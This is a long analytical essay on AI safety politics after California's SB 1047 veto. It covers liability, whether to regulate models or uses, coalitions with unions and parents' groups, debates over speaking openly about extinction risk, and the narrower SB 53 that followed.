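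A catastrophe could still cost more than any company could pay. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Weil proposed adding punitive damages to victims' compensation after smaller accidents that show a catastrophe was possible. If such an accident had a 10 percent chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be about $9.9 billion to make the developer's expected loss equal the expected harm. He also proposed compulsory insurance, which would raise the amount a company could pay and require it to convince an insurer that its model was safe.

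The arithmetic is sound, but following it would require a court to take nearly everything a company owns over an accident that may have hurt few people. It is hard to imagine Newsom signing that. Still, Weil's argument exposes a gap in Kohler and Klaus's, because the reasonable care that existing law may well demand may not be enough.

### Rules for models or rules for uses

Newsom's veto message pointed towards rules on how people use AI, which Ball and Mowshowitz both dreaded, though they had been on opposite sides of SB 1047. The bill would have applied mainly to the few companies able to spend $100 million on a model, whereas rules on use apply to whoever uses AI, including hospitals, landlords and schools. Legislators usually promise to cover only "high stakes" uses, but Hyperdimensional pointed out that such categories grow. In American policy, "critical infrastructure" now includes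 casinos and ballparks. Ball added that one of Newsom's own orders required firms seeking state contracts to document every use they made of generative AI.

Mowshowitz also expected the duties to be harsher. SB 1047 required reasonable care, while California's other AI bills mostly required people to do or prevent something unconditionally. Samuel Hammond, an economist who writes on AI policy, predicted that opponents would "regret not accepting the narrow approach" and that California's next attempt would be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell", a reference to the actors' union that had backed SB 1047. Ball conceded that worse bills were possible, and his remedy was for people to be "smarter, friendlier, and less cynical".

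Mowshowitz also objected that, for catastrophic risk, nobody could enforce rules on uses. Alexander asked whether the plan was to regulate al-Qaeda if it adapted one of Meta's models for terrorism. Anthropic argued that because companies sell chatbots as general products, no regulator can list in advance everything a customer might do with one, while the expensive base model is comparatively easy to track. It allowed that distinctions by use might make more sense for the products other businesses build on top of the base model.

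Lofgren and Eshoo had a better alternative than the one Alexander mocked. They wanted federal control of the physical tools needed to make a biological or chemical weapon, which would bind suppliers even if a terrorist ignored the law. But these controls would not address cyberattacks, which need no special materials.

The warning that worse rules would follow the defeat of SB 1047 is based on the assumption that a law on models would have taken their place. But California was already passing broader rules alongside laws on models. Before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom had signed a bill that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. It has no $100 million threshold, and it covers open models too. Wiener himself described SB 1047 as one piece of a larger puzzle. Hammond's prediction therefore depended on disappointed safety advocates supporting the broader bills, as some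 were threatening to do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan later argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should cover large AI developers themselves instead of particular models or uses. This would meet Ball's own objection about o1, because a company's duties would no longer depend on how much computing went into training each model.

### Who would oppose the next bill?

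Ball expected people who had fought SB 1047 to accept a modest bill if its sponsors were serious about compromise. Alexander expected most of them to fight any binding rule, in which case advocates would lose little by asking for what they wanted. Anthropic's change of position could not settle the disagreement, because the company had agreed with the bill's aims from the start and was therefore the easiest large developer to win over.

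If Google, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz dropped their opposition to a bill without new liability, or fought it less hard, Ball was right that concessions could weaken the opposition. If they fought it just as hard, Alexander was right that concessions could not. The test came in 2025 with SB 53, which a legislative analysis called "much narrower than its predecessor".

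## Whether to join forces with unions, artists and parents

Besides making the bill milder, advocates could try to outnumber its opponents. Just after the veto, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who works on how to do the most good, asked on X whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front" for an omnibus AI bill. The term was used for the 1930s alliances of communists, socialists and liberals against fascism. The bill would have combined SB 1047 with rules addressing the concerns of unions, actors, campaigners against disinformation and critics of present-day AI.

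Some opponents took talk of new alliances as a threat. When one of SB 1047's co-sponsors talked about returning with "new allies", Ball replied that she basically meant the dockworkers who were about to strike and shut down American ports.

### What the first coalition wanted

SB 1047's supporters had already recruited unions and women's groups, though many of them came late. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety* (2024) published letters sent to Newsom in September, when the bill was already on his desk. The letters came from SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, with 160,000 members; the National Organization for Women, with about 500,000; and Fund Her, which helps progressive women win office in California. The Service Employees International Union, with nearly 2 million members, also backed the bill.

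These groups supported SB 1047 for different reasons. Actors had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and had won a rule that studios must get their consent and pay them before making digital copies of them. SAG-AFTRA's letter covered the bill's precautions against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but drew on its members' experience with deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, argued that the dangers experts described would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women, and saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies to account. Fund Her's founder and ParentsTogether Action (2024) both pointed to the harm social media had done to children. ParentsTogether Action, which claims to represent more than 3 million families, was tired of "playing catch up".

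By September nobody could amend the bill, so these groups could only endorse it as it stood and pursue their own demands through other bills. That month, at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters, Newsom signed two laws on digital replicas of living and dead performers, the union announced. A group of Hollywood artists thanked him for both laws in a letter and added that SB 1047 was about protecting everyone, The Verge reported. In March 2025, the union turned to its next project and co-sponsored a bill on the use of copyrighted work to train AI (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

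One partner, Economic Security California Action, did have its own provision in SB 1047. It wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford to train large models. Alexander's sources told him that someone had apparently made a deal to combine CalCompute and the safety rules in one bill. On the day of the veto, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) expressed regret at the loss of both.

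The SB 1047 coalition was therefore looser than the popular front Wiblin had in mind. Most of its members endorsed a bill about catastrophes and got what they wanted from other bills. Separate bills kept SB 1047 focused, but they also let Newsom please the actors and veto the safety bill within the same two weeks. A combined bill would have forced him to sign or veto the two together.

The coalition also looked bigger than it was. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the co-sponsors Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists the Iron Workers, the food workers' union, the California Federation of Labor Unions and more than 180 artists among their supporters, and reports that over 4,000 people phoned the governor's office in September. SAG-AFTRA, NOW and SEIU alone had about 2.7 million members,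 so even if every caller belonged to one of them, only about one member in 650 called. Many members lived outside California and had no reason to call. Still, Newsom could see that the leaders of these groups cared about the bill, but he had little sign that their members did.

### The case for a bigger coalition

A year earlier, Alexander would have told Ball not to worry about an alliance with the left, because the left would never have accepted one. He changed his mind when socialist magazines covered SB 1047 fairly. Socialists had long accused people who worried about AI catastrophe of exaggerating the power of the industry's products to advertise them. Alexander had taken this for a routine insult, but on Astral Codex Ten he suggested that the left had sincerely believed it, and that fighting the industry over SB 1047 had answered the accusation. He also thought the two sides' worries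 had become more alike, since AI safety people now talked about bioterrorism, war and inequality as well as runaway superintelligence.

Alexander's evidence was weak. One of his two examples was Lovely's article in Jacobin, but he acknowledged that Lovely already belonged to effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI safety grew. The other was Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs. Robinson had changed his mind and come to take AI seriously after using it, but SB 1047 had little to do with that.

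Suspicion of established safety groups also continued after the bill's defeat. In 2026 Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, accused them of "coziness around AI development", according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. But Sanders was by then speaking at length about existential risk, and in February he had visited Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky at the Berkeley offices of Soares's institute, which Yudkowsky founded.

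Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) that the safety movement would never match the industry's money and influence unless it allied itself with constituencies that could add their power to its own. McCoy expected Congress to pass something on AI eventually, and thought the organised groups that turned up would shape it. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, wanted advocates to seek out anyone with a grievance about AI, including parents worried about chatbots and neighbours of new data centres. Sherman's main worry was extinction, but he thought advocates would have to take "side roads" to reach that issue.

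McCoy responded to the fear that such allies would forget about extinction by arguing that both groups were fighting the same problem, an unaccountable group of investors and executives gathering enormous power. He saw lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as results of it. His argument is partly right, since public oversight of the companies might serve both causes. But a government could tax the companies heavily, protect every job and still let them build a system that nobody can control.

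Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode Justice (now Encode), said in a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that recruiting unions and actors for SB 1047 had made a later bill, SB 53, easier to pass. She said the campaign had accustomed legislators to the idea of regulating frontier AI, built a working relationship with Wiener's office and got Newsom's attention. She conceded that alarm in Sacramento at new reasoning models and the report by Newsom's experts had also helped.

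At least one ally from the SB 1047 fight, ParentsTogether Action, was among the 23 groups that signed a letter for SB 53 (Encode, 2025). Most of the other signers worked on children, young people or technology. SAG-AFTRA, SEIU and NOW did not sign, although they may have helped in other ways. It is hard to tell how much the coalition added to what SB 1047 would have achieved without it, because Newsom appointed his experts in response to the whole fight.

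### The case against

Ball disliked the actors' support for SB 1047. He wrote in Hyperdimensional that some of them dismissed the risk of catastrophe but backed the bill because they liked anything that hurt AI. He feared that AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause", though he admitted that this "could even work". He thought most safety advocates were optimists about technology who feared one particular outcome, and that people like him could bargain with them. If they joined the general opposition to AI, he would lose the opponents with whom he had most in common.

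Mowshowitz agreed, but left more room for allies. He would accept stricter rules on deepfakes or copyright than he thought ideal if the bill also contained what he needed. But he ruled out backing a destructive bill for the sake of the damage it would do. Opponents had falsely accused SB 1047's supporters of doing that, and he did not want to make the accusation true. He also worried that ordinary liberals and conservatives could end up writing AI laws that leave out extinction risk, because they vastly outnumber the people who spend their time on it.

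A 2026 essay, *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, argues that safety advocates cannot avoid politics when they ask governments to control computing power or make rich companies liable, but should stay out of "hobby politics", such as immigration or the Middle East, which makes them less credible to people who disagree. Under this rule, they could ally with a union over a liability bill but could not adopt the rest of the union's programme to keep the alliance going. A request to support that programme would be harder to refuse once the union had helped with the bill.

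The most detailed case against a mass movement is *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), by Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. Leicht argues that movements hold together around specific demands and people feel betrayed when those demands change, but useful AI policy changes with the technology. A movement built on pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would have an unworkable demand today. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union united people with very different motives around one goal, but it could not move them to another cause afterwards.

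Some movements can change their demands successfully because their progress is measurable. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits, and everyone can still see whether fewer people are dying. There is no similar measure for the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expected a broad movement to drift towards jobs, the environment or dislike of large companies, where its members could see results. Politicians could then satisfy it with almost any law on AI.

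Leicht also thought that building a movement would undermine the support AI safety already had. Politicians care less about the votes of a few thousand protesters than about the wider public mood they seem to represent. If a safety foundation paid to organise the protest, it is no longer good evidence of that mood. Leicht later explained that he didn't object to the public engaging with AI, only to people cultivating that engagement as a strategy.

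A dispute in early 2026 gives this some support. Several child safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI coalition after learning that OpenAI was funding it. Hidden money from a company is worse than an open grant from a charity, but Leicht's opponents in Washington already trace safety groups' funding and use it to dismiss the groups.

Finally, Leicht worried that the public would judge careful experts by the behaviour of the angriest protesters. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a firebomb attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI,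 which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer, by contrast with Leicht, argued that a broad movement would have given such anger a peaceful outlet, though a single attack is consistent with either view.

Research on other movements does not settle whether AI safety advocates should form these alliances. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, found that Insulate Britain's unpopular road blockades raised the profile of home insulation and that moderate groups then made progress, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025). Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart. He doubts that it can when both have the same funders.

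Events have supported his claim about changing demands less well. SB 53 asked for published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, all of which were in SB 1047, and the Illinois legislature returned to outside audits in 2026. Leicht would reply that such measures are too dull to draw street protests, and he is probably right. But a coalition of established organisations can support a dull bill without protests, and he did not object to such coalitions.

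Leicht instead proposed, in *A Coalition For The Future* (2025), a deal between safety advocates and supporters of faster AI development, since both believe the technology will transform the world. Safety advocates would get federal safety rules, and supporters of faster development would get relief from many state laws. He thought they should make the deal before populists took over the issue.

### How a coalition loses its purpose

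Critics of broad alliances often warn of dilution, meaning that a coalition can ask only for what all its members support. For example, a safety group might want outside audits of AI developers, a union notice before employers automate jobs, and a parents' group limits on chatbots for children. If each can veto the joint demand, they may settle for a disclosure rule that none of them much wanted. If they instead put all three demands in one bill, employers and app makers join the AI developers in opposing it. If the bill's author then has to drop a demand, it is likely to be the audits, because the fewest voters care about them.

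Leicht's argument fits the second case. Environmental and labour groups have larger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe, so he expects them to win whenever the coalition must choose. Mowshowitz's condition, that he must also get what he needs, doesn't help much here. An advocate may not learn that it has failed until the last week of negotiations, when withdrawing means turning on allies.

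Revanur called dilution a fair concern. Her coalition against federal preemption mostly avoided it, because people with different goals can oppose the same thing more easily than they can agree on what to support. For bills that Encode supports, she described two safeguards. The first is that Encode decides in advance what it will not support. When a partner asks for help with a child safety bill, Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, checks what the bill would do to free speech. The second is trust. Allies who have worked alongside Encode in several fights will phone about a clause they dislike, listen to the explanation and often accept it.

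Neither firm limits nor trust fully answers the objection. Firm limits keep Encode from endorsing a bad bill, but they cannot stop its partners from passing a bill that ignores catastrophic risk. Trust works best on details, so a union leader may defer to Encode on how to define a safety incident, but can hardly give up members' jobs to preserve a good working relationship.

PauseAI protects its purpose differently, by welcoming people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solution, a pause. Its demand is therefore hard to dilute, but the condition excludes people who want something less than a pause and some who think a pause would do harm. In March 2026, Leicht called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*.

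### Why Encode gave up its chapters

Encode tried to build its own movement before it turned to coalition work. Revanur founded Encode in 2020, at 15, because she was concerned about algorithms in criminal justice. At the time, she thought the main danger was that people would trust unreliable systems. She began to worry about catastrophe only after ChatGPT appeared. By the time of SB 1047, Encode claimed about a thousand young members spread across every inhabited continent.

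The volunteers, mostly high school and college students, could flood a congressional office with phone calls. But Revanur found it very hard to turn the calls into political results and decided the work wasn't worth the effort. She also came to doubt that she could honestly speak for them. People's opinions about AI varied widely and were often half-formed, so she couldn't claim to be the voice of the people without inventing some of their views.

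Encode now brings together groups that already have a position and lets them speak for themselves. On AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner), for example, it works with child safety groups and mothers who blame these products for their children's deaths.

This is close to what Leicht recommends. He wanted narrow organisations that could credibly represent one constituency, such as workers or artists, and he named Encode as a good example. Such groups are harder to capture, and a scandal at one does less damage to the others. He disagrees with McCoy and Sherman, who want to mobilise the general public. Revanur's experience supports him on one point, since a thousand enthusiastic volunteers helped her less than a few established membership organisations.

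### What people fear from AI

The public dislikes AI but worries relatively little about extinction. In an NBC News poll reported in spring 2026, voters on balance viewed AI more negatively than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. A 2025 poll by Seismic found extinction at the bottom of the list of AI worries in every demographic group. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked fairly high.

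*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. The article also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition takes less effort than going to a march, so the gap in commitment is smaller than the gap in numbers, but the petition did stop a data centre.

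McCoy and Leicht can both cite these findings. If the risk of extinction moves so few people, those trying to prevent it need allies, but those allies have little reason to keep it among their shared demands when bargaining starts. The polls measure fear of extinction, though, and the disputed laws cover more than that. SB 1047 also dealt with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which many voters worry about. A safety group can work with those voters on cyberattacks without asking anyone to change which risks they fear most.

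### What ended up in the bills

SB 53, the first law to result from the fight, contained little for the allies. Economic Security California Action got part of what it wanted because the law kept a plan for CalCompute, but actors and unions got no new rights over AI at work. The child safety groups that signed Encode's letter asked for nothing specific to children. They argued that whistleblowers could have warned the public years earlier if social media companies had faced similar rules.

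The unions put their demands into a separate bill, SB 7, on employers' use of automated systems to manage workers. Teachers, nurses, firefighters and machinists were among those who urged Newsom to sign it, in a letter published by the digital rights group EFF (2025). He vetoed it two weeks after signing the safety bill, SB 53. In 2024 he had signed the laws actors wanted and vetoed SB 1047. Keeping the bills separate protected each from dilution, but in both years it let the governor sign one ally's bill and veto the other's.

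SB 53 lost a major safety provision when its sponsors gave up outside audits in negotiations. Revanur regretted the loss but did not blame the unions or the parents' groups. By her account, the industry also tried to remove coverage of models that companies use internally without releasing them, but safety specialists who were present kept it in the bill. New York's RAISE Act ended up almost identical to SB 53, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*, so it offers no evidence that a broader coalition displaced safety provisions there either.

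Utah offers a closer test, because its bill, HB 286, combined the two causes. Its sponsor, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, took most of the text from SB 53, kept the catastrophic risk provisions, and added a duty to publish plans for protecting children from harms such as encouragement to hurt themselves. In one poll, 89 percent of Trump voters wanted Congress to put child safety ahead of the technology industry's growth. Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill* (2026) reported that the White House still declared itself "categorically opposed" to the bill.

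In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill closest to Wiblin's omnibus. It would ban new data centres until Congress passed laws that made AI "safe and effective", shared its economic gains and stopped it from raising utility bills. Shakeel Hashim noted in Transformer that the bill never defined "safe" or "effective". A later Congress could therefore meet the safety condition with a weak law, while anyone could check whether electricity bills had gone up. At the launch Sanders talked about extinction, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement.

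The bill had almost no chance of passing, so it doesn't show what the allies would have given up to get it enacted. Hashim nonetheless concluded that safety was a "very junior partner" in the movement against AI. He still thought joining the populists might be the only way to get extinction risk considered at all, if they could build a coalition that cared about both kinds of harm. In that spring's primaries in North Carolina and California, safety advocates were already at odds with progressive candidates who gave extinction little weight.

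## The case for speaking openly about extinction

Broad alliances appeal to safety advocates partly because so few people seem willing to act on the risk of extinction. Nate Soares, who runs the research institute MIRI, thinks advocates made this problem worse by avoiding the subject, and that SB 1047 was an example. He made this argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published in June 2025, nine months after the veto.

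### A bill that made the danger look ordinary

Soares expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's understanding. Friends of his helped draft SB 1047, and he advised them to name this threat and write rules strong enough to avert it. He says the first drafts had only "the faintest of teeth" and the legislature soon removed them, leaving more or less a request that companies submit an annual safety report.

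Soares thinks politicians judged how serious the danger was by the remedy they were asked to support. People who believed that everyone was about to die would ask for more than paperwork, so legislators had reason to suspect another motive, most obviously regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. As evidence, Soares quoted two Republicans. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, a senator from Ohio until he became vice president, said it would entrench the companies that already dominated the industry. Soares concluded that politicians had not understood the bill to be about extinction.

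His description of the bill is unfair. The final text required reasonable care as well as reports, and the early version already covered a model that goes rogue, according to *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, on Astral Codex Ten. But a weaker form of his argument still holds, because penalties capped at a fraction of a model's computing cost are an odd fit for a law meant to prevent human extinction.

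Soares uses "courage" to mean saying what you think the main danger is, and he is happy for people to say it politely. He would fault someone who worries most about superintelligence but talks to a senator about terrorists and bioweapons, though not someone who really does worry most about bioweapons. His criticism of SB 1047 therefore depends on what its drafters privately feared. He commended Wiener for addressing lesser threats, but guessed that the drafters would have written a very different bill if they had thought the whole world already shared their fears.

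A little evidence suggests that frank talk helped start the bill. According to Alexander, a former girlfriend of his explained AI risk to a state senator, after deciding what to say during the drive to his office. Months later she heard that he had taken it to heart, so if she mentioned extinction, it did not put him off.

In the comments on the forum version of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares went further and called the bill's effect on the debate "somewhere between neutral and quite bad". He thought the visible damage might include turning Cruz and Vance against AI regulation and hardening Newsom and Pelosi against doing much. He also suspected a less visible effect on the Overton window, the range of political opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. If even the people most worried about AI asked only for safety reports, he reasoned, others would conclude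 that safety reports were roughly what the problem required.

### Would a bolder bill have done better?

One of the bill's drafters, an unnamed friend of Soares, drew the opposite lesson from the veto. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and might have become law if its sponsors had watered it down a little more.

The summer of 2024 gives that theory mixed support. Opposition in the Senate grew even as Wiener weakened the bill, but the Senate still passed it. By September, only Newsom's opinion mattered, and nobody knows whether one more concession would have satisfied him.

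A commenter whom others in the thread call Buck raised a similar objection to Soares's argument. Buck thought a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and asked which opponents would have supported the bill if it had been stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely would not have.

Soares answered that he had wanted a bill built around the threat of extinction, not SB 1047 with a few more restrictions and some mention of that threat. His bill would have said openly that it addressed a looming danger described by scientists and industry leaders. He did not name anyone who would have changed sides, and said he had no strong view on whether such a bill would have been more likely to pass. He recalled telling the drafters at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he admitted that this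 memory might be hindsight.

Soares can accept Buck's point about votes and still prefer a bill that fails but forces legislators to argue about extinction. Buck valued the actual bill more highly because he thought it would have reduced the risk of AI taking over, even though it fell far short of all he wanted from regulation.

Soares made one argument about the odds, which was that since Newsom is known to have vetoed SB 1047, a different bill might have had a better chance, even if it looked less promising beforehand. That is true, but it also applies to the drafter's milder bill.

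Newsom's stated reasons also do little to support Soares's argument. Newsom already accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe, and he asked for evidence. That evidence would have been harder to supply for a bill about extinction. Advocates can cite real cyberattacks when they warn of worse ones, but they have no comparable precedent for human extinction.

Soares acknowledged that the veto did not settle his disagreement with the drafter. Both of their theories predict a veto, the drafter's because the bill was so controversial and Soares's because it was too timid to persuade Newsom. If each theory gives the veto a 70 percent chance, someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand has no reason to favor either one afterward.

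Deciding between the two views would require knowing how Newsom responded to both a milder bill and a bolder one. He signed the milder SB 53 in 2025, which supports the drafter's view, but only on what could become law. His experts had reported and the technology had advanced by then, which may also have influenced him. He never received the bolder bill Soares had in mind.

### What Cruz and Vance were talking about

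Vance made his remark on 11 July 2024 at a hearing in Washington on data privacy and AI. The transcript is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2025). He introduced the subject as a concern "in this building and across Washington", and he was worried about what Congress might do, though he could have had SB 1047 in mind, since it had already passed the California Senate.

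He said he worried that convincing chatbots would help predators reach children, but he feared that such legitimate concerns would become an excuse for regulating too early. He described the chief executives of large technology companies coming to talk about AI's "terrible safety dangers" and urging Congress to act quickly. He suspected that the resulting rules would benefit those companies.

This fits Soares's theory badly. Vance became suspicious both because people sounded alarmed and because the alarm came from companies with something to gain. Soares could fairly reply that the same warning might have gone over better coming from someone with nothing to gain. Vance's distrust of the big companies also went beyond AI. Axios (2024) noted a few days after the hearing that he had praised Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had challenged concentration in the technology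 industry.

Soares gives no date for the Cruz quotation, but Cruz was making the same argument in July 2023, seven months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. After a classified briefing on AI and national security, he told Fox News that Democrats wanted regulations so strict that they would stifle innovation and allow China "to take the lead".

Cruz had also heard about extinction, and at the July 2024 hearing he accused the Biden administration and some colleagues of relying on "hysterical doomsday prophecies" to justify federal control. Later that month, his committee met to consider several federal AI bills. In remarks the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he mocked the idea of a new bureaucracy that would prevent, among other things, the "annihilation of the human race". He described what he called regulatory capture,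 in which AI companies exaggerate how dangerous their products are, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the rules that protect them from competition.

So Cruz had already heard the warnings about extinction, and he thought they were a means of regulatory capture. In another statement from the Biden years, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*, he said that AI "is not a murderous robot" and complained that colleagues had embraced doomsday scenarios. He seems unlikely to have viewed a California bill more favorably if it had opened with extinction.

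Cruz's position barely moved after the veto either. In early 2025, Elon Musk told him on Cruz's podcast that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of machines taking over within ten years. Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese, according to Government Technology's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI*. Townhall (2026) reported that in June 2026 he still described AI as a contest between American freedom and Chinese control. SB 1047 may have given him another example to complain about, but it cannot have created a view he held before the bill existed.

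Soares took the podcast as a good sign, because Cruz was at least discussing the right danger. Vance's comments in 2025 also encouraged him. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast in which AI escapes human control, and an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause development if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Some of Soares's friends thought Vance's answer was terrible news.

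Both readings seem partly right. Vance was taking loss of control more seriously than he had at the hearing, but his concern led him to the race with China, which was Cruz's reason for not regulating. Advocates who persuade a politician that AI could kill everyone still have to explain why the United States should not try to build it first. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, planned to use such fears against Cruz's proposal to block state AI laws. Its advertisements would remind conservative audiences that several Republicans had expressed alarm about superhuman AI "going rogue," including Cruz, who evidently could voice that fear and still oppose regulation.

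The claim about Democrats has also held up poorly. Three months after Soares's post, Newsom signed SB 53. Pelosi's statement relied on Li's argument about open models, and stronger language about extinction would not have answered that argument.

### What book endorsements can show

Soares had newer evidence that people were ready for blunt talk. The advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, was much better than he had expected. It also surprised the drafter, who told him the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people could say in politics.

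Soares explained how he had collected the endorsements. He and Yudkowsky wrote to very famous people, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, but few replied. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said there was no time. People they were distantly connected to, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, mostly responded warmly.

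Five out of seven is a striking result for a book with that title, even in so small a group, and it counts against the belief that serious people will shun anyone who mentions extinction. But praising a book does not require anyone to choose a remedy, impose costs on a company or face its lobbyists at the next election. As Soares summarised them, many of the warm reactions amounted to agreeing that people should be discussing the issue.

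Elected officials' reactions would tell us the most about a bill, but most officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none of them had yet been willing to endorse it publicly. They may have been waiting for someone else to go first, as Soares hoped, or they may have seen a political risk that the other readers did not face. The drafter cautioned that although frankness seemed to be working in 2025, this did not mean it would have worked in 2023, when the bill was taking shape.

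Buck thought the change in Washington came almost entirely from AI becoming more capable. Soares disagreed, since congressional staff had received him well in the summer of 2023. He also described a dinner in late 2024 where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a much bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

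The official is anonymous, so the story is hard to evaluate. If it is typical, some advocates have been softening their message for people who already feared worse than the advocates were telling them.

### How voters and officials respond

Better evidence about officials comes from Britain. ControlAI, a campaign group that talks openly about extinction, used a team of three to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures. They did so publicly, unlike the book's private admirers in Congress. But they did not have to vote for a particular law, and Britain's AI bill stayed stalled.

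Voters' views are harder to interpret. In one American survey quoted under Soares's post, 55 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and only 12 percent disagreed. But in the British experiment on willingness to act, which Social Change Lab published in March 2026, extinction scored far below environmental harm (100), job losses (58) and harm to relationships (38). People apparently find it much easier to agree that extinction would be bad than to think of anything they should do about it.

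The trend in opinion is also discouraging. The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Advocates talked more about existential risk during that period, which may not have caused the fall but did not prevent it.

The technology founder who reported the British experiment in a 2026 essay accepted that opening with extinction worked for ControlAI with parliamentarians. But the founder concluded that advocates addressing the public should start with close, specific harms, such as harm to children from chatbots, and widen the conversation from there. The model was Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of anger over a teenager's death and ended up covering much more than the content she had seen. The Act is a precedent for widening a law, but it dealt only with harms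 people could already observe, so moving from chatbots to superintelligence would be a bigger step.

PauseAI's experience suggests that many people who worry about other harms from AI never come to worry about extinction. A commenter who had spent about a year there once believed that people who joined over other harms would do so eventually, much as some vegans start with the environment and later care about animals. But when the group got its material shared in a Facebook community of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, nobody took it up. Its campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The commenter now wants extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does.

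This conflicts with the experiment less than it seems to, because Social Change Lab measured which harms make the general public willing to act, while PauseAI was looking for recruits. An artist angry about copyright can act on that anger without joining PauseAI. Talk of extinction also doesn't seem to distract people from other harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms.

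Others in the thread pointed out that people can speak frankly without predicting certain doom. One commenter disagreed with the title of Soares's book but agreed that people should state their concerns without embarrassment. Another, who put the risk closer to 25 percent, could not honestly tell officials that AI development was ridiculous and should stop, because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. This commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who were right to want the Shah gone but thought too little about what would replace him.

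All of this is compatible with Soares's rule that people should say what they believe. The rule may even allow for a different opening line. Unlike SB 1047's text, which never mentioned extinction, an advocate who begins with chatbots and children and gets to extinction a few minutes later has still told the audience what the main danger is.

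## SB 53: what giving up liability bought

Soares had wanted a bolder bill, but the advocates of a narrower one got what they wanted when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It was less clear whether the bill had passed because it was narrower, and whether its remaining provisions were worth having.

### What Wiener says he learned

On the law podcast *Scaling Laws*, three weeks after SB 53 was signed, Wiener described SB 1047 as a liability law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). "That didn't fly," he said, so he made SB 53 a transparency law.

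This time Wiener began with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and said he would consider adding more once Newsom's experts had reported. This was close to Ball's advice to take up the pieces of SB 1047 separately, although Wiener eventually put several of them back into one bill.

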